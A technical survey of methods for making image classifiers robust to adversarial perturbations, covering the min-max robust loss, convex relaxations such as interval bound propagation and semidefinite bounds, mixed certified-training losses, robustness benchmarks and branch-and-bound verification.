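# Making Classifiers Robust to Adversarial Perturbations: Convex Relaxations, Adversarial Training and Post-Processing

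## Adversarial perturbations and the robust loss

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a classifier err. The usual example is a change to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice. A classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. A classifier is robust to changes of a given size if no change of that size makes it err. The three main approaches to building robust classifiers are training that keeps a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss low, training on the perturbed inputs that an attack finds, and modifying a classifier after training.

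These methods all respond to a gap in ordinary training. A classifier has parameters θ, which for a neural network are its weights, and a loss L(θ, x, y) that is large when the classifier gives a low score to the correct label y of an input x. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over a set of labelled examples, in the hope that the average will also be low on new inputs from the same source. This is called empirical risk minimization. Inputs that the source almost never produces have almost no influence on the average. For example, a camera will almost never produce the same photograph with every pixel shifted up or down in one particular pattern, so the loss on that image can be very large while the average stays near zero. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) conclude that adversarial examples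 should not be surprising, since the training objective makes no allowance for an adversary.

A network's error on unaltered images can fall during training while its error on attacked images rises. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, describes a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. The network got 3.1% of the unaltered test images wrong after one pass through the training data and 1.1% after ten. On test images that an attack had altered by up to a tenth of the brightness range per pixel, the error rose from 66.7% to 70.8% over the same ten passes.

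Security researchers encountered the problem before deep learning researchers did. Spammers had long evaded linear filters, and Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, extended the attack to non-linear classifiers by using gradient descent to lower the classifier's score within a fixed distance of the starting file. They tested it on malware in PDF files, which the classifier recognized by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and five to ten additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep image classifiers. On MNIST, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy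 to 0%, whereas 51% of digits were still classified correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable. Some of the perturbed images also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then showed that a single gradient computation could produce such images, which made both attacks and defences fast enough to study at scale.

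### Perturbation sets and the min-max problem

A classifier's robustness is defined with respect to the changes an attacker may make. The perturbation set of an input x contains the altered versions x + δ from which the attacker may choose. In most of the literature, it contains every point within distance ε of x under a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so an attacker limited to an ℓ2 ball can change a few pixels by a larger amount or all of them by a smaller amount.

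The most common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A colour image stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every number up or down by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. (Some papers keep the original scale and write ε = 8 instead.) The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cat, truck and aeroplane. Each image is 32 pixels square, so it has 3,072 numbers. With 17 possible values for each number, the perturbation set of one CIFAR-10 image contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, distinct images, far too many to check one by one.

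For comparison, the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 steps to every number or 127 steps to a single number. A perturbation that changes every number by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, well over this budget. Robustness is therefore a different property for each choice of norm and radius.

The choice of ε is a convention within two limits. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. An attacker who can move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label. Between these limits, researchers pick a radius small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout the perturbation set. They accept that small rotations, shifts and changes of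 colour mostly fall outside this set, even though these also preserve the label.

With the set fixed, the robust loss of an example is the largest loss anywhere in its perturbation set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in place of the ordinary loss in the training objective and obtained the problem that the rest of the field works on:

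$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Because the maximization is inside, the attacker chooses δ knowing θ and can tailor δ to it. A classifier that handles a fixed list of perturbations may still have a high robust loss, since the attacker can choose one that isn't on the list.

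Robust error is the share of examples for which the classifier mislabels at least one point in the perturbation set. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With this loss, a robust loss below log 2 (about 0.69) on an example means that the classifier gives the correct label more than half the probability at every point in the set, so no allowed perturbation can change its answer. Driving the robust loss to nearly zero on every example would therefore make the robust error on those examples zero. When zero is out of reach, it is harder to tell whether minimizing the robust loss also minimizes robust error.

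### The linear case

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the classifier answer with the sign of w·x + b. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation δ adds y(w·δ) to it, and under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can choose each entry of δ separately. The most damaging choice moves entry i by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin, δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ), and costs the classifier ε|wᵢ|. Adding these up gives the worst margin:

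$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Let w = (1, −2, 0.5), b = 0, y = +1 and x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The margin is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the classifier is right. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from the first and third entries and adds 0.1 to the second. This gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), with a margin of 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.05 = −0.05, so the predicted label flips. The result matches the formula, since ‖w‖₁ = 3.5 and 0.3 − 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.05. If the perturbation is instead bounded by ε in the ℓ2 norm, the margin falls by at most ε‖w‖₂ ≈ 0.23, to about 0.07, and the prediction stays correct.

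Of the eight ways to move all three entries by ±0.1, only the one above flips the label. In high dimensions, a chosen perturbation has a much larger effect than a random one. If all d weights have the same size m, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by εmd, while a random pattern of signs typically moves it by about εm√d, because most of the contributions cancel. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio is about 55. This is why a classifier can label an image correctly under heavy random noise but mislabel it under a faint, deliberate perturbation. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the exact attack with ε = 0.25 to a logistic regression model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s, its error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

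Training against the worst case is no harder here than ordinary training. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which falls as the margin grows, so its maximum over the perturbation set occurs at the worst margin:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

In the example it rises from 0.7 to 1.05. The second argument is a linear term in w and b plus a norm, so it is convex. The larger of zero and a convex function is also convex, so the robust hinge loss is convex and standard solvers find its global minimum.

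The idea predates the work on deep networks. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that the ordinary norm-regularized support vector machine is already robust to an attacker who divides a total budget c among all the training examples. If no linear classifier separates the data, at least one example lies on the wrong side, so its hinge loss is active, and the attacker can do no better than use the whole budget on that example. For ℓ∞ disturbances, this adds exactly c‖w‖₁ to the total loss, which is the usual regularization penalty.

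Giving each example its own ε-ball leads to a different objective, in which the term ε‖w‖₁ sits inside each hinge. The term has no effect on examples whose margin exceeds 1 + ε‖w‖₁, whereas a regularization penalty always applies. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, describe Xu and colleagues' theorem as if it covered separate balls, which is more than Xu and colleagues proved. The distinction matters in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained MNIST networks on perturbed inputs at ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept the network's training error above 5%.

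### What changes in a deep network

Goodfellow and colleagues believed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason as linear models. Modern networks use units that are linear over most of their range because this makes them easier to train, so they argued that a perturbation computed as if the network were linear should also work on a deep network. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, this one-step attack at ε = 0.3 reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gave evidence against the linear explanation. It counted the linear pieces a network passes through along a line in input space, and found significantly more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack can succeed without exact linearity because it only requires the loss to be higher at the end of the step. Even when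 it succeeds, it may not find the maximum loss.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to break the formula. Its units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let the margin after a perturbation δ be

$$0.02+\max(0,\delta+0.1)-4\max(0,\delta-0.04)$$

with ε = 0.1. At δ = 0 the margin is 0.12 and slopes upward, so the linear rule moves δ to −0.1, where the margin is 0.02 and the answer is still right. At δ = +0.1, however, the second unit has switched on and the margin is −0.02. The classifier is vulnerable, and an attacker who follows the slope from the starting point will miss it. A cautious defender could bound each unit on its own instead. The first contributes at least 0 and the second subtracts at most 0.24, so the margin can never fall below −0.22. That bound is valid and far too pessimistic, because the two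 extremes occur at opposite ends of the interval.

Real networks have many thousands of such switches, and finding the exact worst case is NP-hard. The three approaches avoid this computation in different ways. Convex relaxations replace the inner maximum with a provable upper bound and train the network to make that bound small. A small bound guarantees a small robust loss, but a very loose bound can lead to training against attacks that cannot happen. Adversarial training runs an attack and trains on the loss it reaches. This loss can be lower than the true maximum but never higher, so the network may keep weaknesses that the attack did not find. Post-processing does not try to solve the min-max problem during training. It takes an existing classifier and changes its inputs, its internals or how it combines its outputs, so that the finished system resists perturbations that the original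 did not.

### Measuring robustness

The same difficulty affects measurement, so papers report several kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs a classifier labels correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a given attack has searched their perturbation sets. Certified accuracy is the share proven to be labeled correctly throughout their perturbation sets. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, an attack breaks 40 of those, and a verification method proves 35 safe. Clean accuracy is then 90%, empirical robust accuracy 50% and certified accuracy 35%. The true robust accuracy is anywhere from 35% to 50%, because 15 images survived the attack but were not proven safe, and a better attack or proof might settle them.

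An empirical estimate of robustness is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, and for years researchers chose and tuned their own attacks. To remove that choice, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the perturbation set whenever it leaves. Both versions automatically shorten their steps when progress stalls. The first increases the cross-entropy loss, but the gradient of this loss nearly vanishes if a classifier multiplies all its scores by a large constant, even though its decisions stay the same. The second avoids this problem by using a ratio of score differences,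 which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the classifier without using gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

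*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The leaderboard ranks models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and at 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. If another attack has reduced a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard lists that lower accuracy as well. In March 2021 the top model in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking had a clean accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of 66.6%.

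*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since simple detectors flag AutoAttack's images almost perfectly. It also argues that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not carry over to larger ones. The detection result is reasonable grounds for not using the RobustBench leaderboard to predict robustness to real attacks. It is weaker evidence for relying on detectors, because AutoAttack is not designed to evade them.

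Croce and colleagues also restricted the leaderboard to classifiers that have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimization procedure while classifying. Models that break these conditions often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust, and testing them properly requires an attack designed for each one. The conditions exclude much of the work on modifying trained classifiers, including any system that classifies by a vote over freshly drawn noisy copies of its input.

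## Minimizing a provable upper bound with convex relaxations

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against the next one. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, looked effective until Carlini and Wagner designed a stronger attack. In early 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated seven defences from a single conference. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, argued that attackers were winning this arms race, and that fooling a high-stakes system even once can be very harmful. They instead trained networks with a provable upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set. The bound holds against every attack that stays inside the set, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by someone who knows all the weights.

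A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1. After 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points, the network still classified the worst image found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set then found an image that the network classified as a "two".

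Training on an upper bound also fails more safely than training on an attack. The loss that an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, point out that a lower bound looks best where it is loosest, so an optimizer may drift towards weights that defeat the attack without making the model robust. A loose upper bound instead overstates the worst-case loss, so the optimizer tends to avoid weights for which the bound is loose.

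The proof is also useful after deployment, when the correct label is unknown. Wong and Kolter's method can check whether the predicted label stays the same throughout the ball around an incoming image. If it does, no perturbation within the budget could have produced that image from one that the network correctly gives a different label. The check flags some harmless images but catches every attack of this kind. The guarantee covers only the chosen perturbation set. Wong and Kolter note that patterned glasses have fooled face recognition with changes larger than any small ℓ∞ budget allows.

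### Why exact verification is hard

Ideally, we would compute the robust loss exactly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT into a question about a ReLU network. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". 3-SAT is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

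The translation uses one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the penalty ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 0 if at least one term is true and 1 if all are false. The sum of these penalties over all clauses is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

The difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. Setting every input to one half makes each clause's terms add up to 1.5, so every penalty vanishes whether or not the formula has a solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with an extra pair of ReLUs, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the pair lets them through. Their repair uses ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which equals |x − ½| and reaches its maximum on [0, 1] only at the two ends. With n variables,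 the repaired network computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right|-\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

This output is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 for some input in the box exactly when the formula has a solution. The box is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½, so maximizing the output over it is the same kind of problem as the attacker's. The network has only one hidden layer and one output, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

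Finding the worst case is hard because some ReLUs can switch between active (passing their input through) and inactive (outputting zero). If the state of every ReLU is known, the network is linear and a standard solver finds the worst case quickly. With n undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. Reluplex postpones splitting into these cases and avoids many of the splits, which let Katz and colleagues prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs. But these networks had only five inputs, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

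### Intervals and triangles

A convex relaxation replaces the set of values that the network can take with a larger convex set, and minimizes the margin over it. Because the larger set contains all the original values, the minimum found is equal to or below the true minimum. If it is positive, no allowed perturbation changes the label.

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

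$$1.5-|x| = 1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The margin is smallest at the two ends, where it is 0.5, so the classifier is robust on the whole interval. We now check which relaxations can prove this.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Here each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so IBP subtracts 1 twice and gets a bound of −0.5, which certifies nothing. The two ReLUs can't both output 1, because one outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1, but IBP doesn't keep track of how they are related.

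The triangle relaxation keeps part of that connection. Let a be the input of a ReLU and z its output, and suppose a is known to lie between l and u. If l is positive or u is negative, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and needs no relaxation. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is ambiguous, and its graph has a bend at zero. The smallest convex set containing this bent graph is a triangle, which three inequalities describe:

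$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z\le \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}$$

The last one is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so the outputs are at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The triangle relaxation therefore finds the true minimum.

The triangle relaxation does equally well on the two-unit network of the previous section. It gives a bound of −0.02, which is the true margin at the worst perturbation, while bounding each unit separately gave −0.22. In both cases the minimum happens to lie at an end of the interval, where the triangles touch the ReLU graphs. Between the ends, the triangles also allow values that the ReLUs cannot output. For example, a ReLU outputs 0 at a = 0, but the triangle for l = −1 and u = 1 allows any value from 0 to 0.5. In a deep network,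 the extra values allowed in one layer also widen the range of inputs to the next.

### The linear program and its dual

The triangles of all ambiguous ReLUs, the equations of the linear layers and the limits on the input are the constraints of a linear program whose variables are the values of all the network's units. Minimizing the score of the correct class minus the score of one wrong class under these constraints gives a lower bound on that margin. Certification requires a positive bound for every wrong class.

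Solving such a program for each image and each wrong class at every training step would be far too slow. Wong and Kolter avoided this by using the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has. Any feasible point of the dual, however crude, gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, whereas stopping a solver early on the original problem gives a value that may be too high to serve as one.

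They showed that feasible dual points have the form of a backward pass through the network, almost the same computation as ordinary backpropagation. The pass starts from the margin and works towards the input, and it replaces each ReLU with a line:

- An active ReLU becomes z = a and an inactive one z = 0.
- If an ambiguous ReLU lowers the margin, its output could be as large as the triangle allows, so the upper edge takes its place.
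- If an ambiguous ReLU raises the margin, a line z = αa from below takes its place, with any slope α between 0 and 1.

The pass ends at the input with a linear function w·x + b that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x is w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁, the same formula as for linear classifiers. In the running example, both ReLUs lower the margin, and the pass gives 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel, leaving 0.5.

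The best slopes α would make the bound as tight as the linear program's. Wong and Kolter instead fixed α at u/(u − l), the slope of the upper edge, which can make the bound much looser on some networks. For the margin 0.2 + ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the fixed slope is 1/2 and gives a lower bound of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while the linear program and IBP both give the exact minimum, 0.2.

The triangles also need values of l and u for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter computed these layer by layer with the same backward pass. This step took the most computation, equivalent to processing one extra sample for each input dimension, plus more for each ambiguous unit. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, training a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers took about five hours on one graphics processor and required between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

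The network had a clean accuracy of 98.2% and a certified accuracy of 94.2%. It correctly classified 95.9% of the test images under the PGD attack, so its true robust accuracy was between 94.2% and 95.9%. For an ordinarily trained network of the same design, the certified accuracy was 0% and the accuracy under PGD was 18.3%, which left a much wider range.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Triangle relaxations treat each ReLU separately once the input is fixed, while semidefinite relaxations can describe how several units vary together. Raghunathan and colleagues first applied a semidefinite relaxation to networks with a single hidden layer. They started from the fact that the margin can fall by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient in the ball. In such a network, the gradient depends on the input only through which ReLUs are on, so they let each ReLU's slope vary freely between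 0 and 1 and looked for the worst combination. This problem is still hard, but it is similar to splitting a graph's nodes into two groups to cut as many edges as possible, and it has a well-known semidefinite relaxation.

Two features made the relaxation practical for training. The relaxed problem does not depend on the input, so one solution for each pair of classes works for all images. Evaluating its dual requires little more than computing the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and the dual variables were optimized together with the weights. The trained MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 95.8% and a certified accuracy of 65% at ε = 0.1.

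A second construction works at any depth. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of a ReLU in three conditions:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z(z-a)=0$$

The third condition forces z to equal either 0 or a, and the first two make it the larger of the two. Only the third condition, which contains a product, is non-convex. The method introduces a new variable for each product of two unit values and arranges these variables in a matrix P, which makes all three conditions linear. If the entries are products of single numbers, P has rank one. The relaxation drops the rank requirement and requires only that P be positive semidefinite, a weaker, convex condition which means that its entries are dot products of vectors.

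A network with two inputs between −1 and 1 shows how the bounds differ. Suppose an attacker wants to maximize ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum is 2, at x₁ = 1. Interval bounds give 4, since each ReLU alone can reach 2. The triangle relaxation gives 3, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 it allows each output to be 1.5 when it is really 1. The semidefinite bound is 1 + √2, about 2.41. It is tighter because the two ReLUs share their inputs, and the matrix condition limits how far both outputs can exceed their true values at once.

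The gap can grow with the size of the network. For a network with m hidden units, d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the linear program's bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound grows only like m√d + d√m. They also tested three trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The table gives the share of 1,000 test digits that survived a PGD attack and the share each method certified.

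| Network trained with | Survived PGD | Semidefinite, any depth | Linear program | Semidefinite, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer semidefinite bound | 85% | 80% | 3% | 65% |
| Linear program | 82% | 80% | 78% | 7% |
| PGD attacks | 91% | 82% | 0% | does not apply |

The new bound works on all three networks, while the older bounds work only on networks trained for them. It is also the only one that certifies any digits for the network trained on attacks. However, it took about 25 minutes per digit on a four-core processor, compared with five minutes for the linear program, and the solvers of the time could not handle convolutional networks. These limits make it impractical to compute inside a training loop.

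### From bounds to a verified loss

Training needs a loss, and any of these relaxations can supply one. Let mⱼ be a proved lower bound on the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong class j. The verified loss is the cross-entropy with these bounds in place of the real differences:

$$L_{\text{ver}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-m_j}\Big)$$

Cross-entropy depends only on score differences, and it falls when any of them grows. At every point in the perturbation set, each difference is at least mⱼ, so the loss there is at most L_ver. The verified loss is therefore an upper bound on the robust loss. The bound may be loose even if each mⱼ is exact, because the worst point may differ from one wrong class to another.

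In the running example, the true worst margin is 0.5, so the robust loss is 0.47. The triangle relaxation gives the same value, while IBP gives log(1 + e^0.5) = 0.97. A value below log 2, or 0.69, certifies the example, so the triangle relaxation certifies it and IBP does not.

Given how badly it does on this small network, IBP looks like a poor choice for training. Its advantage is cost. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, it needs only the midpoint μ and the half-width r of each interval:

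$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is applied to the two ends of each interval directly. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per pass through the MNIST training data for a small network, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for training on PGD attacks and two minutes for a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

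They also made the bound a little tighter by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of scores. If two scores are 2 + h and h, and the hidden unit h lies between 0 and 1, bounding each score separately gives a difference of at least 2 − 1 = 1. Subtracting first cancels h and gives exactly 2.

A network with random initial weights can't start from the full budget. If a unit has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, its interval is ten times as wide as those of its inputs, and a few such layers turn even ε = 8/255 into bounds that contain almost no information. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ε = 0, at which the verified loss equals the ordinary loss, and slowly raised it to the target or somewhat beyond. Over the same period they shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the verified one:

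$$\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{ver}}$$

with κ going from 1 down to ½. Their experiments showed that the gradual increase of ε was necessary. As it grows, the optimizer finds weights for which the intervals stay narrow. Later work shortened this phase, which at first lasted for hundreds of passes through the data, with better initial weights and extra regularization.

With this schedule, the crudest relaxation set new records for certified accuracy, which rose from 80.7% to 92.0% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and from 21.8% to 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The next section discusses why loose bounds can train better networks than tight ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that reaching 32.0% on CIFAR-10 required an additional loss on PGD-attacked images, and that certified accuracy was 27.1%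 without it. Gowal and colleagues also certified 6.1% of test images on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, at ε = 1/255. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would get 0.1%, but clean accuracy was only 16%.

### CROWN-IBP

IBP training was fast, but Zhang and colleagues found that it often diverged on its own. They combined it with CROWN, a backward pass of the kind described above, with lower slopes chosen separately for each ReLU. Most of the computation in such methods goes into finding l and u for the hidden units. CROWN-IBP gets these from a fast interval pass and uses the backward pass only once, for the final margins. The computation for that backward pass then grows with the number of classes, which is ten for MNIST and CIFAR-10, rather than with the number of hidden units.

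In the running example this gives 0.5, the same as the full triangle relaxation, because intervals are exact for the inputs of the first layer of ReLUs. In deeper networks the intervals are too wide, so the triangles are too large and the bound is looser than full CROWN's.

The training loss uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds,

$$(1-\beta)\,m_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

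An average of two valid lower bounds is also valid, so the loss still bounds the robust loss from above. Training can begin with the tighter bound, while IBP's is nearly useless, and then move towards IBP. It helps to keep both because neither is always better. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 8/255, intervals certified 26.7% of test images and CROWN only 17.3%. The margin 0.2 + ReLU(x) above shows how this can happen, because a single lower line can fall below zero even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

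CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 to 93.0%. On CIFAR-10, it reached 33.1% at ε = 8/255 and 54.0% at ε = 2/255. IBP reached 44.1% at ε = 2/255 when verified with interval bounds alone. On a small MNIST network, Wong and Kolter's approach took eight times as long as CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory, even when sped up with random projections.

### Losses that mix proofs and attacks

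The verified loss overestimates the true worst-case loss and the loss found by an attack underestimates it, so more recent methods train on a loss between the two. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the two leading methods.

SABR (Müller et al., 2023) runs IBP on a small part of the perturbation set. A PGD attack first looks for a damaging point. SABR then places a box around that point, with a width that is a fraction τ of the full ball's, and propagates intervals for this box only. Fewer ReLUs are ambiguous in a small box, so the intervals stay much narrower. In the running example, an attack may find x = 1. With τ = 0.2, a box that stays inside the allowed range runs from 0.6 to 1. Throughout this box, the second ReLU is inactive and the first outputs at most 1, so IBP gives the exact answer of 0.5.

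MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues in 2024, computes both losses and adds them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{ver}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

where L_adv is the loss at the point that the attack found. With α = 1 this is IBP training and with α = 0 adversarial training. Small values of α leave the network freer to fit the data, since the interval bounds then contribute little to the loss.

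The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are no longer upper bounds. In the two-unit network of the previous section, with ε = 0.1, an attack that follows the slope ends at δ = −0.1 and misses the error at δ = +0.1. SABR with τ = 0.2 then examines only the perturbations from −0.1 to −0.06. The smallest margin there is 0.02, so the example counts as safe. MTL-IBP includes the interval bound of −0.22, but with α = 0.05 the weighted sum is 0.689, just below log 2, even though the attacker can change the label.

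A low training loss therefore no longer proves that the network is robust on its training examples. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, call the mixed objectives unsound approximations for this reason, and certify their networks by a separate verification after training. If the verification method is sound, its guarantees hold in full, because a certificate applies to one set of weights and one input, and its validity does not depend on how the weights were trained. The mixed loss may reduce the number of inputs for which a proof succeeds, and only running the verification shows how many succeed.

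Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, keeps the IBP term and changes the other term. Their network learns to match, on an attacked image, the class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives on the unaltered image. This improved certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over matching the two networks' internal features in a common set-up.

The sequence of published records makes the progress from mixed losses look clearer than it is. Most papers tuned a method for a single trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, then compared it with results that other papers had tuned for their own trade-offs. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched each method's settings for the whole range of good trade-offs. They found that many published configurations were poorly tuned and that the gains of recent years were much smaller than the papers had claimed, especially for larger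 perturbations. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

### Certifying the finished network

After training there is time for a more careful proof. A complete verifier settles every case if it runs long enough, and most now use branch and bound. For one test image and one wrong class it works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin with a relaxation. If the bound is positive, this case is proved.
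2. Otherwise, look for an actual perturbation with a negative margin. If there is one, the image is not robust.
3. If neither succeeds, choose an ambiguous ReLU and split the problem into two, one in which its input is at least zero and one in which it is at most zero.
4. Treat each half in the same way. The image is robust against this class if every branch ends in a proof.

Each split makes one ReLU linear in each branch, which tightens the relaxation in both. In the running example, one split is enough even for IBP. If x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, which gives a bound of 0.5. The other half is symmetric. Once no ambiguous ReLUs remain, a linear program gives the exact answer, so the procedure always ends. In the worst case, n ambiguous ReLUs require 2ⁿ branches.

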